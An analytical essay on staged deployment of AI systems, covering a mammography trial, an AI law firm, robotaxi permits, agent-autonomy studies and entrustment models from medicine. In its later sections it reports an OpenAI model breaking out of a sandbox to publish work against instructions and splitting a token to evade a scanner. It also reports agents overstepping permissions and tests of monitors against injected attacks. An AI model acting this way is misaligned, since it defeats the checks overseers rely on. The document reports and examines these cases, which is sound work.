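Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each scan a score from 1 to 10, which the radiologists could see, and marked suspicious areas on the higher-scoring scans. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, so the program never cleared a scan on its own.

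| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

The AI group needed 44% fewer readings, and its radiologists found 29% more cancers. A planned safety analysis of the first 80,000 women had shown that the detection rate was above the minimum the researchers had set beforehand.

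Finding more cancers can expose women to harmful treatment for some that grow too slowly ever to have hurt them. The AI group had 68 cancers that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the other group, and some of those may be slow-growing. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. A rise in interval cancers would suggest that single reading was missing dangerous tumours.

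The final result appeared in *The Lancet* in January 2026. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. That is 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the method if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and the result met that standard. The trial did not establish that AI support reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes increases.

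This is strong evidence, because random assignment shows what would have happened to similar women without the AI system. But the result comes from one version of one program, used in one part of Sweden by fairly experienced radiologists. The trial also can't separate the effect of choosing which scans get two readers from the effect of showing radiologists the score and the marks. A hospital that uses the system only to choose which scans get two readers might not find the extra cancers.

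MASAI concentrated second readings on a small share of scans, much as the refund shop planned to spend its clerks' time on the payments most likely to be wrong. This was possible because the risk score worked well enough to select those scans. The interval-cancer result came out more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, and in that time the developer could sell newer versions of the program.

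### Garfield AI

In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority, which regulates law firms in England and Wales, announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm to deliver its legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. It drafts reminders, formal demands and court documents. At launch, a reminder letter cost as little as £2. Many small businesses write off such debts because a solicitor would cost more than the claim is worth.

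Before authorising the firm, the regulator asked how it would check the quality of its work, keep information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system cannot propose case law, since language models sometimes invent court decisions. It needs the client's approval before each step. The firm must also carry insurance, and its solicitors are accountable for everything the system produces.

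Philip Young, a solicitor and one of the two founders, planned to check every output himself at first and only a sample later. The client's approval doesn't replace his check. A plumber who is owed £900 can confirm the amount and the customer's name, but probably can't tell whether a claim form puts the legal argument properly. Once Young reads only a sample, most documents will go out without being seen by anyone who knows the law.

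The regulator's announcement gave no error rate or number of documents that would justify sampling. The firm seems to decide when to start, and it has an obvious reason to start early, since a solicitor's time is its main cost at these prices. The ban on case law is more reassuring than the plan to sample, because it removes one kind of error whatever the founder decides. Outsiders could judge the remaining errors if Garfield published how many documents Young had corrected and how serious the mistakes were.

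### California's permits and the fall of Cruise

A company that wants to run driverless taxis in California needs permission from two agencies. The Department of Motor Vehicles issues permits in three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. Companies first run a pilot without fares and then apply for a permit to sell rides.

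The permits also limit where, when and in what weather the cars may drive, so a company can expand its service without changing stage. In 2022 Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, could sell driverless rides only at night and only in part of San Francisco. The rules did not require a company to achieve a specific crash rate before moving to the next stage. In April 2025 the DMV proposed rules that would require at least 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars.

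On 10 August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Cruise and Waymo sell rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. City officials had objected, and the fire department had recorded more than 50 cases of driverless cars getting in the way of its crews, for example by stopping in front of fire engines. The companies answered that their cars had a better injury record than human drivers, which did not address the complaint about obstruction. Within about a week, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

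On 2 October a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The car's software then misclassified the crash as a side collision and tried to pull over as a precaution, dragging her about 20 feet. It would have been safe for the car to stay stopped.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars on 24 October. It found that the cars posed an unreasonable risk to the public and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to the DMV, Cruise had first shown officials a video that ended before the dragging. A law firm that Cruise hired later concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video over a poor connection and had not told the officials what they were missing. Cruise recalled 950 cars. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped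 funding its taxi business that December.

The DMV stopped Cruise because of the severity of one incident and its doubts about what the company was telling it. The number of crashes per mile would not have led to that decision, because one more injury hardly changes the average for a fleet that has driven millions of miles. Staged deployment depends on reports the regulator can trust, since without them it has no basis for allowing the next stage.

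### Waymo's record

Waymo kept its permits and grew. It often gave rides to its own employees before opening a new area or kind of road to the public. By September 2025 its cars had driven 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel, up from 96 million three months earlier. Waymo reports that they had about 90% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

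Kusano and colleagues, who work at Waymo, published the method in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025). They calculate a human crash rate by dividing police-recorded crashes in the cities where Waymo operates by the miles people drive there on similar roads. They adjust this rate for the streets that Waymo's cars use most and for unreported minor injuries. They count all of Waymo's crashes, whoever caused them. Waymo's rate of crashes that injured pedestrians was 92% lower than the human rate. Its rate of crashes that caused serious injury was 85% lower, with a wide confidence interval (39% to 99%) because there were so few.

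Critics accept that the record is good but question what it proves. They point out that the researchers work for the company, and that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars without automatic braking, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. An analysis with the insurer Swiss Re partly answers these objections. It used claims that depend on who was at fault and found 92% fewer injury claims over 25 million miles, but Waymo staff were also among its authors.

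Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of driverless cars, argues that there is too little data to settle the question of deaths. At the human rate used earlier, Waymo would need about 275 million miles without a death. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone. If that crash counts, the required distance rises to about 435 million miles. The fleet may well cover that distance soon, but it will have used several versions of the software and driven on new kinds of road. Waymo opened motorways to the public only in November 2025, and the comparison by Kusano and colleagues excluded them.

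Waymo has also recalled its software several times, usually by sending an update to every car.

| Recall | Vehicles | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | Misjudged the path of a pickup truck under tow |
| June 2024 | 672 | Drove into a utility pole |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Passed school buses that had stopped for children |

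In the incident behind the first recall, two Waymo cars running the same program hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The school-bus fault shows that repairs can be hard to confirm. The school district in Austin, Texas, reported further violations after Waymo told it that an update had dealt with the problem.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed that remote supervision can be overloaded. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm. With lights out across the city, so many cars asked at once that a backlog formed and some cars blocked junctions. An escalation system that works well on an ordinary day can fail when every copy of the agent has the same problem at once.

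### What moved each system forward

MASAI is the only one of these cases with a randomised comparison, and nobody's promotion depended on the results as they came in. The researchers fixed the main measure and the acceptable margin before seeing the results. Waymo's comparison is weaker because the company chose where to drive and did much of the analysis, but it uses far more data than most deployers will ever have. MASAI's evidence concerns missed cancers and Waymo's concerns injuries, while Doctronic's evidence so far is mostly about whether its doctors would have made the same decision as the AI.

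Utah uses fixed counts, such as 250 prescriptions for each group of medicines. Anyone can check a count, and it stops a company from moving on after ten good cases, but it sets only how much evidence the company collects. With no pass mark, Doctronic could complete its 250 reviews with 91% agreement or 80% and still ask for promotion, and the office would have to use its judgement. Legion's agreement is better because it has both a count and a pass mark. California's proposed 50,000 miles has the same weakness as Doctronic's 250 reviews. A human driver would almost always cover that distance without a fatal crash, so a clean record over it is little evidence about the risk of deaths.

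Commercial and political pressure is harder to trace, since officials seldom give it as a reason. General Motors had told investors to expect $1 billion in revenue from Cruise in 2025, and Cruise could not have earned that much by operating only at night in one part of San Francisco. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*, supporters in the legislature presented the Doctronic pilot as a way to lower costs and encourage innovation. The state also had about 40 further proposals waiting. It authorised Nolla's system to write first prescriptions while Doctronic's was still in phase one, before it could see how renewals without prior approval would turn out.

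Pressure can also slow a deployment. After doctors objected in public, the state moved to the stricter count of 250 and tightened the drug list. Doctronic was still under prior approval nine months after the launch, though the state has not said how far the objections caused the delay. Garfield has faced less outside pressure of either kind, so the decision to move to sampling rests with a founder who benefits from the move.

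## Staged deployments of software agents

Programming agents can move to the next stage without the government agency's permission that Doctronic, Cruise and Waymo needed. A user can switch off the approval prompts in seconds, and the developer can change the default for everyone. Most of the evidence on the results comes from developers, who can see what their agents do but also profit when customers use them more.

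### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two sets of data. One comes from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, where researchers can follow a whole session and see when the user approved, interrupted or left the agent alone. The other is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls, which are single actions such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email, by agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. The researchers could see each call and the conversation before it, but not how the calls fitted together into a job. For privacy reasons, Claude classified the material and people did not inspect it.

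Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from the moment the agent starts work until it stops.)

Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other possible explanations for the figures. They cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have been confident from the start. Claude Code also asked for approval by default at the time, so newcomers who had never opened the settings looked cautious.

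The rise in interruptions may not mean closer supervision either. If a new user's turns contain five actions each and an experienced user's contain 20, interrupting 5% of the new user's turns means one interruption per 100 actions, while interrupting 9% of the experienced user's turns means fewer than one per 200. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action is not among the five common reasons that Anthropic lists, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

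The agent also stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. On the most complex tasks, it asked more than twice as often as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Stopping to ask is a form of escalation, but Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop when it should.

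The sample of tool calls gives a broader picture:

| What Claude judged | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| A person was involved, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| A person was involved, on the most complex tasks | 67% |
| A person was involved, on all tasks | 73% |
| The agent had at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions | 80% |
| The action was irreversible | 0.8% |

People were therefore least involved in the hardest work, partly because it isn't easy to approve every step of a job with hundreds of steps. They were probably involved even less than the figures show, because Claude sometimes wrongly identified human involvement. For example, when an agent was only sorting customers' messages, Claude could mistake one of them for a sign that someone was directing the agent. But some companies may review the work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

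The 0.8% is a share of calls, not jobs, and the share of jobs that include an irreversible action could be much higher. A programming agent may make hundreds of separate calls to read and edit files in one job. If the refund agent makes nine look-ups and one payment for each refund, only 10% of its calls are hard to reverse, but every refund includes one. The 0.8% also doesn't reflect severity. In a sample of almost a million calls, it amounts to about 8,000 irreversible actions, and one of them could matter more than all the rest.

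### Can agents handle more autonomy than they get?

Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

Anthropic bases part of its case on Claude Code's longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also giving existing models more freedom. But longer turns don't show that the agent did the work well. The typical turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout, and the longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling.

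The figures for the company's own staff are better evidence because they include results. From August to December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the users worked for the company that builds it. The same pattern would appear if the agent had improved and people had adjusted promptly, without ever leaving any autonomy unused.

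Anthropic also compares its longest turns, at about 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 can complete tasks of nearly five hours. METR's figure is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time, while Anthropic's is how long the agent ran. An agent might therefore finish a five-hour task in 42 minutes. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable, so the gap is weak evidence of an overhang.

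The claim most needs a measure of harm, which the February study lacks. Anthropic's later comparison of flagged sessions does measure harm, but users had chosen their own mode. A better test would randomly assign similar tasks to more or less autonomy, then compare both successes and damage. Someone would also have to examine how the agent worked. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone, so they need to supervise agents while they run.

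The overhang may well exist in programming, where users can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic accepts that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance, so trust could grow more slowly there. It still advises governments not to require approval of every action, because this would cause friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The research on inattentive reviewers supports that advice for routine actions, but the case is much weaker for a $5,000 payment or a change to someone's medicine.

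### Agents in production

An independent survey suggests that many organisations deliberately limit what their agents can do. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025. Of the systems in the survey, 86 were in production or on trial with users. Not everyone answered every question, so the figures below are based on different numbers of responses.

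Among 60 systems, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 case studies, the team had laid out the sequence of work in advance. For instance, one agent that helps clinicians get insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and then identifies risks. It completes each part by itself but can't change the order or the goal. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with rigorous automated checks.

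A limit on steps is a crude control. The refund agent could look up an order, read a photograph, apply the policy and pay $5,000 in fewer than ten steps. The other limits that Pan and colleagues describe are more useful to the shop:

- An agent that investigates faults in computer systems can read data and write reports, but engineers make any changes.
- Agents that can write changes do so in an isolated copy, where fixed rules check the result before it reaches the live system.
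- One company's agent has the same access rights as the employee using it.
- Another sees only a simplified interface, which hides the details of the live system.

Teams often began with their own employees, because mistakes there did less harm and an expert was nearby. About 52% of the systems mainly served employees and 40% served outside customers. Starting with employees is sensible for many agents, but it is a poor test of the refund agent because few employees will try to cheat it.

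The evidence behind these deployments was often limited. Three-quarters of the teams interviewed had no set of test tasks with known answers, and relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions. People checked results for 74% of the 31 systems with data on evaluation. Some teams had a second model score each answer, sent low-scoring answers to experts, and had people read a random sample of the high-scoring ones.

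Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, events for agent developers and referrals from teams, so their sample probably leans towards teams that are proud of their systems. They warn against treating the percentages as fixed rates for the whole industry. Models have improved since 2025, and teams may have loosened their step limits. The reasons for the limits are more durable. Teams reported that errors increased with task complexity, that many results were hard to verify, and that a newer model could break an agent built around an older one. If those reasons still hold, part of Anthropic's overhang is a margin of safety that organisations have chosen to keep.

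The two studies also give different impressions of where agents are used. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls Anthropic counted, and no other field for more than a few percent. Pan and colleagues found agents in 26 fields, with finance and banking almost as common as technology. Both findings can be right because Pan and colleagues counted systems rather than tool calls, and a programming agent makes far more calls in a day than one that prepares insurance forms. The Decoder's headline claim that agents "barely exist" outside software engineering therefore goes too far.

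### Changing the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode, the automated monitor described earlier, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In an update dated 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week. Administrators at large organisations will get notice before the change reaches them.

In the February study, people had to opt out of approvals, and most newcomers didn't. A newcomer's first session now starts without approvals, although a second model checks the riskier actions. The new default therefore gives every user's agent a level of autonomy that only some users had chosen, and Anthropic ran or paid for the tests used to justify the change.

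For one of those tests, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real programming work. Anthropic strengthened the monitor against the attacks Apollo showed it, and Apollo then retested the monitor on attacks it had withheld. The monitor caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its overall miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% figure includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so the miss rate on new attacks may be higher.

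Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether hidden instructions in web pages and other material could make an agent leak data or commit fraud. It ran 72 attacks ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. By the rule of three, this gives an upper bound of about 4% on the success rate of new attacks of the same kind. The bound would be about 0.4% if all 720 runs were independent, but repeated runs of the same attack are not. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older model, and a criminal who refined them against the current one might do better.

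Anthropic also describes three cases in which the monitor blocked an action by an agent inside the company. For each case, the last column of the table lists a limit outside the model that could also have stopped the action.

| Situation | What the agent tried to do | Additional limit |
|---|---|---|
| An upload to an internal drive failed | Publish the report on a public code-sharing site | No access to public sites from that session |
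| A long session on shared computers | Stop processes across about 2,000 groups of programs and delete running training jobs | Credentials that cover only the user's own jobs |
| A request for read-only access to billing | Choose a role with full administrative control | A ban on agents granting administrator roles |

In the third case, the request was harmless and an ordinary log would have shown it as approved. The error was that the agent chose a role that did not match the request, so a clerk who looked only at the request would have missed it. The first case shows that an agent can leave its operating envelope while trying to help. Similarly, a refund agent whose payment fails might try to pay the customer by another route, so the shop should specify that the agent stops instead.

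Anthropic has recently made the monitor's rules stricter. It now checks whether the destination of a code upload is public or private, and it never approves sending secrets outside, even if the user asks. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

Reports from deployers are encouraging but prove less than Anthropic suggests. The payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because its engineers had grown tired of permission prompts and begun to bypass the checks altogether. The monitor has since blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions, which Anthropic presents as evidence that it is useful. But the monitor also blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions in the test described earlier. At that rate, a session with 26 harmless checked actions has about a 10% chance of at least one needless block. Gusto would have to read a sample of the blocked actions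 to find out what the monitor is catching.

### How the laboratories grade their own use

Anthropic and OpenAI also publish figures on how much of their own research their agents do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* gives a starting point of 1% in March, which is compatible with Mint's account.

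The figure comes from a scale by the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no person involved. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

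This scale measures how people and AI divide the work, not authority. Two tasks at AL4 could be supervised very differently, with one researcher reading every result and another glancing at a summary. Anthropic based the estimate on internal messages and documents, and has acknowledged that its own models did the rating. A model that overrates its own contribution would raise the score, so it would be useful for outside researchers to rate a sample of the same tasks as a check.

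About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August. An automated monitor checked every action before it took effect. It blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or one in 47,000. A second system reads records of the work afterwards. Mint reports that this system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and that about 50 of those reach a person.

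That is one flagged record in 2,000. Researchers also watch their own agents, so people see more than those 50 cases. But the safety of the rest depends heavily on how well the automated systems choose which cases to show people. Planting dangerous actions could test this, but the low block rate can't show how well the systems choose, just as an approval rate can't show how well a human reviewer judges.

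OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company had, by its own measure, built an automated "research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet from January to July 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks its agents did that would have taken a person an estimated four to eight hours.

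The figure doesn't show how many tasks would have failed without help. A researcher may have intervened to rescue a failing task, or may simply have changed their mind. The figure also leaves out tasks with uncertain outcomes, and an AI classifier judged the results. Even so, it gives deployers a reason not to assume that an agent will succeed as often alone as it does with a skilled researcher nearby.

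Supervising these agents could soon take more time than the researchers have. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person in the research organisation worked. A researcher can't follow that much work closely and also do their own, although some of it may be slow or repetitive and need little attention.

The 26% and the "over half" can't be compared, because Anthropic counted a share of all its research work, while OpenAI counted interventions in one group of successful tasks. No outside party had audited either figure when it was published, and both companies benefit if customers and investors believe their agents can do research.

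METR has since provided a partial check on Anthropic, working with the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026 with access to unpublished results and interviews with staff. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, an Argentine report that cites the Associated Press, gives METR's main estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants, not replacements, which is more consistent with Anthropic's AL3 figure than with fully independent work.

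The check is seriously limited because Anthropic could remove confidential information from the published report and, as METR acknowledged, removed most of the evidence METR thought most useful. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement more than usual. That is still better than relying on the company alone, because METR's researchers saw material that the public could not.

### OpenAI pauses a long-running model

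In 2026 OpenAI withdrew its own staff's access to an agent and later restored it. The company's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. A limited group of staff used it under monitoring. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying to get around it.

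In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the model followed the contest's instructions to submit work on GitHub. It spent an hour finding a weakness in the isolated environment that was supposed to block outside access, then made a public submission.

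OpenAI soon closed the submission but could not take back the information in it, because other entrants had already seen it. Six later record-setting entries cite the submission, including one from Claude Opus 4.7, a rival company's model.

In another case, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions from the server that ran an evaluation. A scanner blocked the attempt after detecting an access token, a string of characters that works like a password. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran, so the scanner did not detect the whole token. It wrote openly in its comments to the user that it was doing this to get past the scanner. A check on single actions fails here for the same reason it fails against a split refund.

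OpenAI paused access and made four changes. It turned the failures into new tests. It trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks, because its recall had worsened as a task went on. It added a monitor that reads the full record of the work and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. It also made sessions easier for users to inspect and control.

OpenAI then repeated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It restored limited access and saw no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks from then to 20 July.

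This is close to how withdrawal is supposed to work. The group of users was small, people were watching, and OpenAI fixed specific faults before it allowed the model back. But OpenAI doesn't say how many actions were repeated or caught, so outsiders can't apply the rule of three or any other test to the result. A model may also pass tests built from its past ways around restrictions and still find new ones.

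The severity grades may also be unreliable. One of the "low-severity" actions was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on its machine. It did no damage because it timed out. An organisation should grade such a near miss by the harm it could have done, since a similar command may not time out next time.

Fixing one deployment also didn't secure the company's other systems. On 20 July, the day OpenAI published this account, it temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments because it had discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. The discovery was part of the Hugging Face incident described earlier.

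### Restricting GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI next moved work with GPT-6 Astra into more secure research environments because of what the model could do. On 7 August, early evidence suggested that it might have reached "critical" cyber capability, the level at which the company's own rules call for its strictest precautions.

Computing used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2% the following week. Computing used for the same kind of work with other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the decline. OpenAI treats this as a sign that researchers moved their work to models the new restrictions didn't cover.

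A deployer can expect something similar when it withdraws an agent. If the shop stops the refund agent from handling payments during the Christmas rush, clerks may turn to a general chatbot that nobody has tested for the job. The managers therefore need to tell clerks how to do the work in the meantime and check which tools they are using.

OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and decided to give only a small group of testers access to Astra's full cyber capabilities, Axios reported that month in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Two days later, OpenAI began releasing the model to a limited set of organisations, with wider access to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

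The testers and the public therefore use equally capable models with different permissions. OpenAI plans to expand access and relax the cyber restrictions through its Daybreak programme, so the deployment is staged by both user and function. This staging lets defenders study the model's strongest abilities before criminals can easily use them.

Refusing dangerous requests may do less to prevent attacks that nobody requested, like those Astra carried out in the UK tests with its filters off. A company that gives the model access to its network therefore still needs to limit the agent's credentials.

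## Hiring and licensing as models

Managers deciding what an agent may do often compare it to a new employee. Kate Jones, chief executive of the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body of four British regulators, made the comparison in a September 2026 speech reported by Mondaq. She said an AI system starts as an apprentice with narrow tasks and a supervisor who checks everything. It then becomes a colleague, and increasingly looks like "an employee operating independently within a defined remit". She added that no organisation would hire thousands of people, give them access to customers, data and purchasing, and only then think about supervision.

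In *As AI gains autonomy, enterprises must retain authority*, Ashish Chandra, who runs the company GFF AI, points out that employers rarely let a new employee approve payments or change suppliers' details just because of a brilliant interview. They first define the role, set limits and decide who answers for the consequences.

Most steps in hiring have a counterpart in the refund shop. The interview is the test on last year's cases, and the references are reports from other shops that use the agent. The operating envelope is the job description. Probation is the period of prior approval, appraisal is the regular review of error rates, and dismissal is withdrawing the agent from use. The managers can use this list as a reminder of what to arrange, but not to decide how much evidence to ask for at each step.

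### What hiring tests predict

Employers choose people on fairly weak evidence. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed decades of research comparing candidates' scores with their later job performance. The result for each method is a correlation, where 0 means the score predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. The last column below converts these correlations into chances, where 50% is no better than a coin toss, assuming that scores and performance both follow a bell curve.

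| Selection method | Correlation with job performance | Chance that someone who scores above average also performs above average |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (same questions and scoring for everyone) | 0.42 | 64% |
| Work sample (the candidate does part of the job) | 0.33 | 61% |
| Test of general mental ability | 0.31 | 60% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |

An influential earlier estimate of the correlation between work-sample scores and job performance was 0.54. Employers see only the performance of people they hired, whose scores cover a narrower range than those of all applicants, so researchers adjust the correlations upwards. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers often adjusted them too much.

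The shop can test an agent far more thoroughly than it could test an applicant. It can give the agent 600 refund requests and run each one eight times, whereas nobody applying for a clerk's job would work through them even once. The managers should therefore know more about how the agent handles these kinds of request than they ever knew about their clerks.

Organisations probably know less about how an AI system will handle work they haven't tested than they would about a job candidate. A work sample covers a small part of a job, and the employer assumes that the candidate can manage the rest. That assumption is usually safe with people because human abilities tend to go together and because applicants share much ordinary experience that employers don't test. A clerk who handles ten refunds well will almost certainly recognise that a letter from a court is not a refund request.

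An AI model's score supports fewer conclusions of this kind. The model may have seen thousands of similar questions in training, and its abilities can vary in ways that a person's seldom do. One model mentioned earlier did well on one test of mathematical reasoning and badly on another. *Generative Language Models in Medical Education* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model may answer examination questions correctly and still fail when it meets a hospital's own protocols or a patient's ambiguous story. The shop should therefore give the agent authority only for the kinds of request it has tested the agent on, even though it would trust a new clerk with a wider range.

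### How doctors entrust work to trainees

Medical training is a closer model than ordinary hiring because supervisors can grant authority for one activity at a time. An entrustable professional activity is a unit of clinical work, such as a lumbar puncture in a child or a meeting with a patient's family. Olle ten Cate, in *Entrustment as Assessment* (2016), explains that supervisors ask whether they can trust a trainee to do the activity unsupervised, and why. They answer with one of five levels. The wording of levels 2 to 4 below follows *Bridging the gap*, a study of newly qualified doctors in an emergency department.

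| Level | What the trainee may do | Nearest arrangement for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Be present and observe | Shadow mode |
| 2 | Act under direct, proactive supervision | A clerk approves every refund |
| 3 | Act with a supervisor available on demand | The agent pays, escalates doubtful cases, and a clerk reviews its work afterwards |
| 4 | Act unsupervised | The agent works within limits, with automated monitoring |
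| 5 | Supervise more junior trainees | The agent checks another agent's refunds |

Some programmes divide the levels further. *Development, implementation, and evaluation of entrustable professional activities (EPAs)* describes a programme for training radiation technologists in Taiwan that splits level 3 into three. The supervisor first checks every item, then only the key items, and finally only when needed. The shop would make a similar change when its clerks go from reading every refund to reading a sample.

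Trainees' skills, like AI models', are uneven, so a trainee can be at different levels for different activities. *Longitudinal Assessment of Resident Performance Using Entrustable Professional Activities* reports that 98% of graduating paediatric residents had reached unsupervised practice in newborn care, but only 53% had in behavioural and mental health. An experienced supervisor has seen many trainees and knows where they usually struggle, while a deployer has much less experience of where a new model will fail.

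Supervisors also make smaller decisions every day. *Applying occupational and organizational psychology theory to entrustment decision-making about trainees* gives the example of a student who is about to question a 29-year-old woman with a cough. The supervising doctor might stay in the room or rely on the student's summary afterwards, but would have to reconsider if the patient were a 49-year-old man who also had chest pain. These daily judgements are separate from the formal decision that a trainee may perform an activity unsupervised, for which ten Cate recommends evidence from several sources. The shop's envelope is like the formal decision. Its escalation rules have to replace the daily judgements, so someone must anticipate complications such as chest pain when writing them.

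For the formal decision, according to ten Cate, a trainee needs integrity, reliability and humility as well as ability. By humility he means recognising one's limits and being willing to ask for help. A shop can measure something like humility in an agent by checking whether it escalates the cases it would have got wrong. The scope tests described earlier cover part of integrity.

However, the shop can't take a pass mark from medicine. *Ward rounds in internal medicine*, which validates a checklist for observing trainees, identifies no gold standard for deciding when to entrust them with a task. The supervisor accepts some risk to patients and is accountable for that choice, which is a reason to be careful but doesn't make the judgement accurate.

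### Applying entrustment to AI

Ten Cate also co-wrote *Entrustment and EPAs for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Gin, O’Sullivan and colleagues, 2025), which proposes applying the method to AI tools in the education of health workers. The paper suggests judging a tool for each task, such as screening applications to medical school, by its ability, its integrity (transparency and honesty) and its benevolence (whether it fits ethical principles).

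Patil and colleagues turn the idea into six levels, ordered by how much harm an unreviewed error would do. Formatting and summarising are at level 1. At level 5, AI may inform a committee about which students need help, if the school has validated it locally, keeps an audit trail and lets students appeal. Level 0 is for work that schools should not currently entrust to AI, such as unreviewed grading or admissions decisions. Unlike a trainee, a tool doesn't move up the levels by performing well, because the levels depend on the work. Both papers are proposals, so they don't show that entrustment would prevent AI errors.

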